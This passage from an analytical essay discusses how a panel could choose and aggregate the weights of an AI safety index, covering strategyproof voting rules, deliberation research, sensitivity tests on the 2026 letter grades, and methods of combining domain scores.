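Neither Chloe's nor Ben's false claim would change these weights. More generally, Freeman and colleagues prove that people cannot gain by lying if they want to minimize the total gap between the result and their own ideal. Their proof first holds the phantoms fixed, in which case a false answer can only move a median away from the liar's ideal. The phantoms then have to shift to bring the total back to 100, but this can reduce the liar's total gap by at most as much as the lie increased it.

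An easier way to explain the rule to a panel is as a game. Each member gets one credit per dimension and may spend all, some or none of it, and the weights are proportional to the credits spent. If everyone spends their credits as well as possible, the result is the same as under independent markets. Ana spends credits on Current Harms and Governance, Ben on Current Harms and Existential Safety, and Chloe on Existential Safety alone. The totals are 2 for Current Harms, 1 for Governance and 2 for Existential Safety, which gives weights of 40, 20 and 40 percent. The rule in effect builds in the exaggeration that members might otherwise do themselves, so an honest member is at no disadvantage.

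The rule is also proportional. If six of ten people put all their points on one dimension, three on a second and one on a third, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent. A related rule picks the weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers. People can't gain by lying under that rule either, but it would give the first dimension 100 percent.

But independent markets can give a result that everyone likes less than another possible one. If one person answers 80, 20 and 0 and another answers 80, 0 and 20, the rule gives 60, 20 and 20, although both people would prefer 80, 10 and 10. Freeman and colleagues show that, among rules of this type, only the smallest-distance rule always avoids such results. A publisher therefore has to choose between protecting minorities and never overriding agreement, a value judgement it could leave to a panel.

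### How people judge weights that are not their own

The proof assumes that a person minds a gap equally in every dimension. Suppose Ben cares far more about Current Harms than about the other two. If he claims 90, 10 and 0, the independent markets mechanism gives 50, 25 and 25. Current Harms has the weight he wants, and the other two are 15 points off. He does better by lying if he minds a gap in Current Harms more than twice as much as a gap elsewhere.

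*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) tested such assumptions on a representative sample of Israeli voters. Participants gave their ideal division of a national or municipal budget, then repeatedly chose between two other divisions. Fewer than 10 percent consistently treated increases and decreases alike and gave every item the same importance, as the proof requires. But almost 90 percent made choices consistent with the looser assumption that a division gets worse as it moves further from the ideal in a given direction. Only 1,778 of the 3,408 sets of answers passed the attention checks, so the results come from fairly careful respondents.

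People may well treat budgets and index weights differently. Still, this is a good reason not to tell a panel that lying can never help them. It does not show that anyone would work out how to lie to their advantage, which is much harder under independent markets than under the mean. For a large panel whose members write their weights privately, the mean is probably good enough. The choice between the two rules doesn't matter if both produce the same ranking, which the publisher can check by calculating it each way.

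Lay people can handle a complicated rule if the organiser shows them its effects. In 2025 a Swiss foundation asked 38 residents of Winterthur to divide about 379,000 francs among 121 cultural proposals. The residents defined eight goals, such as inclusion, and weighted them online (Yang and Scheurer, *Komitee Equal Shares*, 2025). An algorithm gave each resident and each goal a virtual budget and funded projects that their combined budgets could cover. The residents then got "voting receipts" showing how much of each project's support came from individuals and how much from the goals. An AI safety index could include a similar receipt for each company, listing its points in each dimension.

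### When to publish several weightings

Merging people's weights can hide a disagreement that changes the ranking. Suppose half a panel gives Current Harms 50 percent of the weight, the other half gives Existential Safety 50 percent, and each half gives 10 percent to every domain other than its favored one. The mean is 30 percent for each of the two disputed domains and 10 percent for each of the others. The table shows a new calculation that applies all three sets of weights to the Summer 2026 letter grades.

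| Company | Present harms first | Catastrophes first | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Z.ai | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The merged weights put Meta fourth by 0.02 points, although the weights of half the panel would put it sixth. A reader who saw only the merged ranking might think Meta and Alibaba Cloud were about equally safe by everyone's standards. Publishing both rankings would show that Meta's rank depends on which harms a reader considers worse.

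Publishing several rankings also lets each company advertise the one that flatters it. Merging the weights makes more sense if the members' weights cluster around one view, or if a regulator needs one number to act on. If the groups' weights differ but their rankings agree, the publisher can print the merged score and note that the rankings agree.

### What deliberation does to disagreement

A panel could also vote on a short list of weightings, but whichever one wins, a majority may prefer another. Suppose a third of the panel prefers "present harms first" to "balanced" and "balanced" to "catastrophes first". Another third prefers balanced, then catastrophes, then harms, and the last third prefers catastrophes, then harms, then balanced. Two thirds of the panel then prefer harms to balanced, two thirds prefer balanced to catastrophes, and two thirds prefer catastrophes to harms.

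This can't happen if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that everyone sees the options as points on the same line, has a favourite, and likes the others less the further they are from it. In the example, the last third of people don't fit this pattern because they like "balanced" least, even though it lies between the other two options. When all preferences are single-peaked, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

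List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to this pattern. They used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. Their measure is

S = people in the largest group whose rankings fit one line / all participants

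S rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 for issues that had received little public attention, such as how the towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, but did not rise on average for the three most prominent issues. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues, so participants mostly came to agree on what the choice was about while still disagreeing about what to do.

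Learning seems to have contributed to the rise in S, which was 0.15 among participants who knew more at the end and 0.05 among the rest. List and colleagues describe an experiment in New Haven in which half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half taxes. It suggests that most of the change came from the discussions themselves.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found a possible exception in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*. In their computer simulations, discussion tended to create circular majorities when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Simulations are weaker evidence than studies of real people, but the result is a reason to check a panel's preferences before and after discussion.

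The public has paid little attention to the weights of an AI index, so the weights resemble the issues on which discussion helped most. But people's preferences over six weights don't naturally fall in order along a single line. For example, a member who cares mainly about whistleblowers has no obvious place between "present harms first" and "catastrophes first". The finding therefore supports letting a panel vote on a few clearly ordered options more than it supports merging six separate weights.

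### Changing the weights in the 2026 index

Once a publisher has the weights, it can test how much they affect the result. The calculations below are new and use the Future of Life Institute's letter grades for six domains. Each calculation raises one domain's weight above one sixth and divides the remaining weight equally among the other five.

| Domain with more weight | Changes in the ranking |
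|---|---|
| Current Harms | DeepSeek passes xAI at 36 percent, Alibaba Cloud passes Meta at 39, Z.ai passes Meta at 44 |
| Risk Assessment | xAI passes Z.ai at 29 percent and Alibaba Cloud at 38 |
| Safety Frameworks | xAI passes Z.ai at 40 percent and Alibaba Cloud at 53 |
| Existential Safety | None |
| Governance and Accountability | None |
| Information Sharing | None |

The 39 percent comes from setting two scores equal. Alibaba Cloud has 1.7 for Current Harms and averages 0.48 on the other five domains, while Meta has 0.7 and averages 1.12. If w is the weight of Current Harms, they tie when

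1.7w + 0.48(1 − w) = 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.64 / 1.64, or 39.0 percent. For Z.ai, which averages 0.34 on the other domains, the answer is 43.8 percent.

Existential Safety is probably the most disputed domain, but giving it more weight never changes the order of the companies. The three leaders have the best grades in it, and the other six all have an F, though rounding down may hide differences between those six.

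The companies form 36 pairs. In 31 of them, one company's letter grade is at least as high as the other's in every domain, so no set of weights can reverse their order. These include all eight pairs with Anthropic, so no weighting of the letter grades can put another company ahead of it. Weights can reverse the order in the other five pairs, which are Meta with Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and xAI with Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

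### What the letters hide

The letter grades omit information that matters in close comparisons. For example, the published totals for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai rank the two companies in the opposite order from their letter grades. The institute also says OpenAI leads Risk Assessment, although OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ there. OpenAI could therefore come first overall if this domain had enough weight.

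The results give the domain grades only as letters, but the published totals limit the possible scores behind them. If the institute rounds every domain score down to a letter, OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for Risk Assessment both lie between 2.3 and 2.7. Even if OpenAI led by the largest possible margin in that domain, it would rank ahead of Anthropic overall only if Risk Assessment carried more than 56 percent of the total weight.

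By the same method, Alibaba Cloud would pass Meta when the weight of Current Harms is somewhere between 38 and 50 percent, and Z.ai would pass it somewhere between 37 and 49 percent. The published figures don't show which would pass Meta first. The estimates of 39 and 44 percent are therefore less precise than they look, but a panel would have to at least double the weight of Current Harms to move Meta down.

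### Why correlated dimensions make weights matter less

Suppose a publisher moves some weight from dimension 2 to dimension 1. Each company's total changes by

amount of weight moved × (score on dimension 1 − score on dimension 2)

If the difference between a company's scores on two dimensions is the same for every company, moving weight from one dimension to the other changes all the totals by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. This happens when scores on the two dimensions are perfectly correlated and equally spread out. Weights matter more when companies have different strengths, because moving weight then raises some companies' totals and lowers others'.

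Current Harms is the domain least correlated with the rest, and the only one in which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai score higher than Meta. Mostly the same companies score well in the other domains, so a panel could change the relative weights of those domains with little effect on the ranking.

Tests of other indices also show both stable and unstable positions. Equal weights would barely have changed the Sentience Readiness Index. China's place in the Global Index on Responsible AI moved a lot in tests that varied the formula and the normalisation as well as the weights. Countries in the middle of a long list often have close scores, so a small change in method can move them many places.

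A ranking can stay the same under different weights and still be wrong, because every weighting uses the same evidence. If reviewers in all six domains reward companies for publishing more, changing the weights can't remove that bias.

### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

Even a panel that agrees on the weights has to decide how to combine the scores. High scores can fully offset low ones in a plain average, less so in a geometric mean, and not at all if only the lowest score counts. The table applies all three methods to the letter grades, with equal weights.

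| Company | Plain average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| The other five | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

In a geometric mean, a single F, worth 0, reduces the score to 0. Six companies therefore tie for last place, and Meta gets no credit for doing better than Mistral in every domain except Existential Safety, where both have an F. If the publisher added 1 to every grade before multiplying and subtracted 1 at the end, Meta would score 0.96 and Mistral 0.09. The result depends on whether an F means a company has done nothing or only that it has the lowest grade on the scale.

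Another option is to keep the average but require a minimum grade in every domain. If the minimum were a D, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass and the other six companies would fail. If it were a C−, every company would fail, because none scored above a D+ in Existential Safety. In both cases, the minimum determines which companies pass, whatever the weights.

Specialists can answer part of the question. Strength in one safeguard makes up for weakness in another if each can stop the same accident on its own, but not if both have to work. A test that detects a dangerous capability prevents nothing if the company has no process for acting on the result, so a high score for testing shouldn't offset a very low one for risk governance.

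The rest is a value judgement, because some dimensions cover harms to different people. Protecting users' privacy doesn't help people who die in a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a company owes each group a basic level of care will want a minimum score for each, while someone who wants the least total harm may accept an average if the scores measure harm.

A panel could make this choice without seeing a formula. The organiser would describe a company with 80 on one dimension and 40 on another, and ask what equal score on both would be just as good. An answer of 60 implies the plain average, 57 the geometric mean, and 40 the lowest score. The answer fixes p in a general formula for two equally weighted dimensions:

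score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls far below 0 it approaches the lowest score. A panel that chose 53 as the combined score for 80 and 40 would get p = −1. Members would need to repeat the exercise with other pairs of scores, since a person who accepts 60 as the combined score for 80 and 40 might reject 50 for 100 and 0.

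The publisher could also print the domain grades without any total. This avoids the problem of compensation and would lose little information in this index. Readers could still see that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of the rest, and that no company does worse than Mistral in any domain. But journalists and investors want one number and might calculate their own, probably with equal weights and no explanation.

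### When weights matter less than dimensions or cutoffs

A panel's weights can change a ranking when companies have different strengths and similar totals, as Meta and Google DeepMind do in SaferAI's ratings. In the *AI Safety Index*, weights could reorder some of the companies ranked fourth to eighth, but they are very unlikely to change the top three.

Adding a dimension could put Google DeepMind above OpenAI, which no weighting of the existing letter grades can do. If the institute added a seventh domain and weighted all seven equally, Google DeepMind would need to score about 1.7 grade points higher than OpenAI in the new one. A lead that large is possible if the new domain covered something the index now ignores, such as jobs. A public that wants a different ranking at the top would therefore have more influence by choosing dimensions than by setting weights.

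Letter grades are much more sensitive to weights than the ranking is. Lowering the weight of Existential Safety from 16.7 percent to about 13 percent would lift Anthropic from a C+ to a B− without changing any company's rank. Rounding to the nearest grade would do the same with the original weights.

An organiser can run these tests before inviting anyone. If the weights people are likely to choose would not change the ranking or the grades, a panel's time is better spent deciding what the index should cover and what a company must do to pass.
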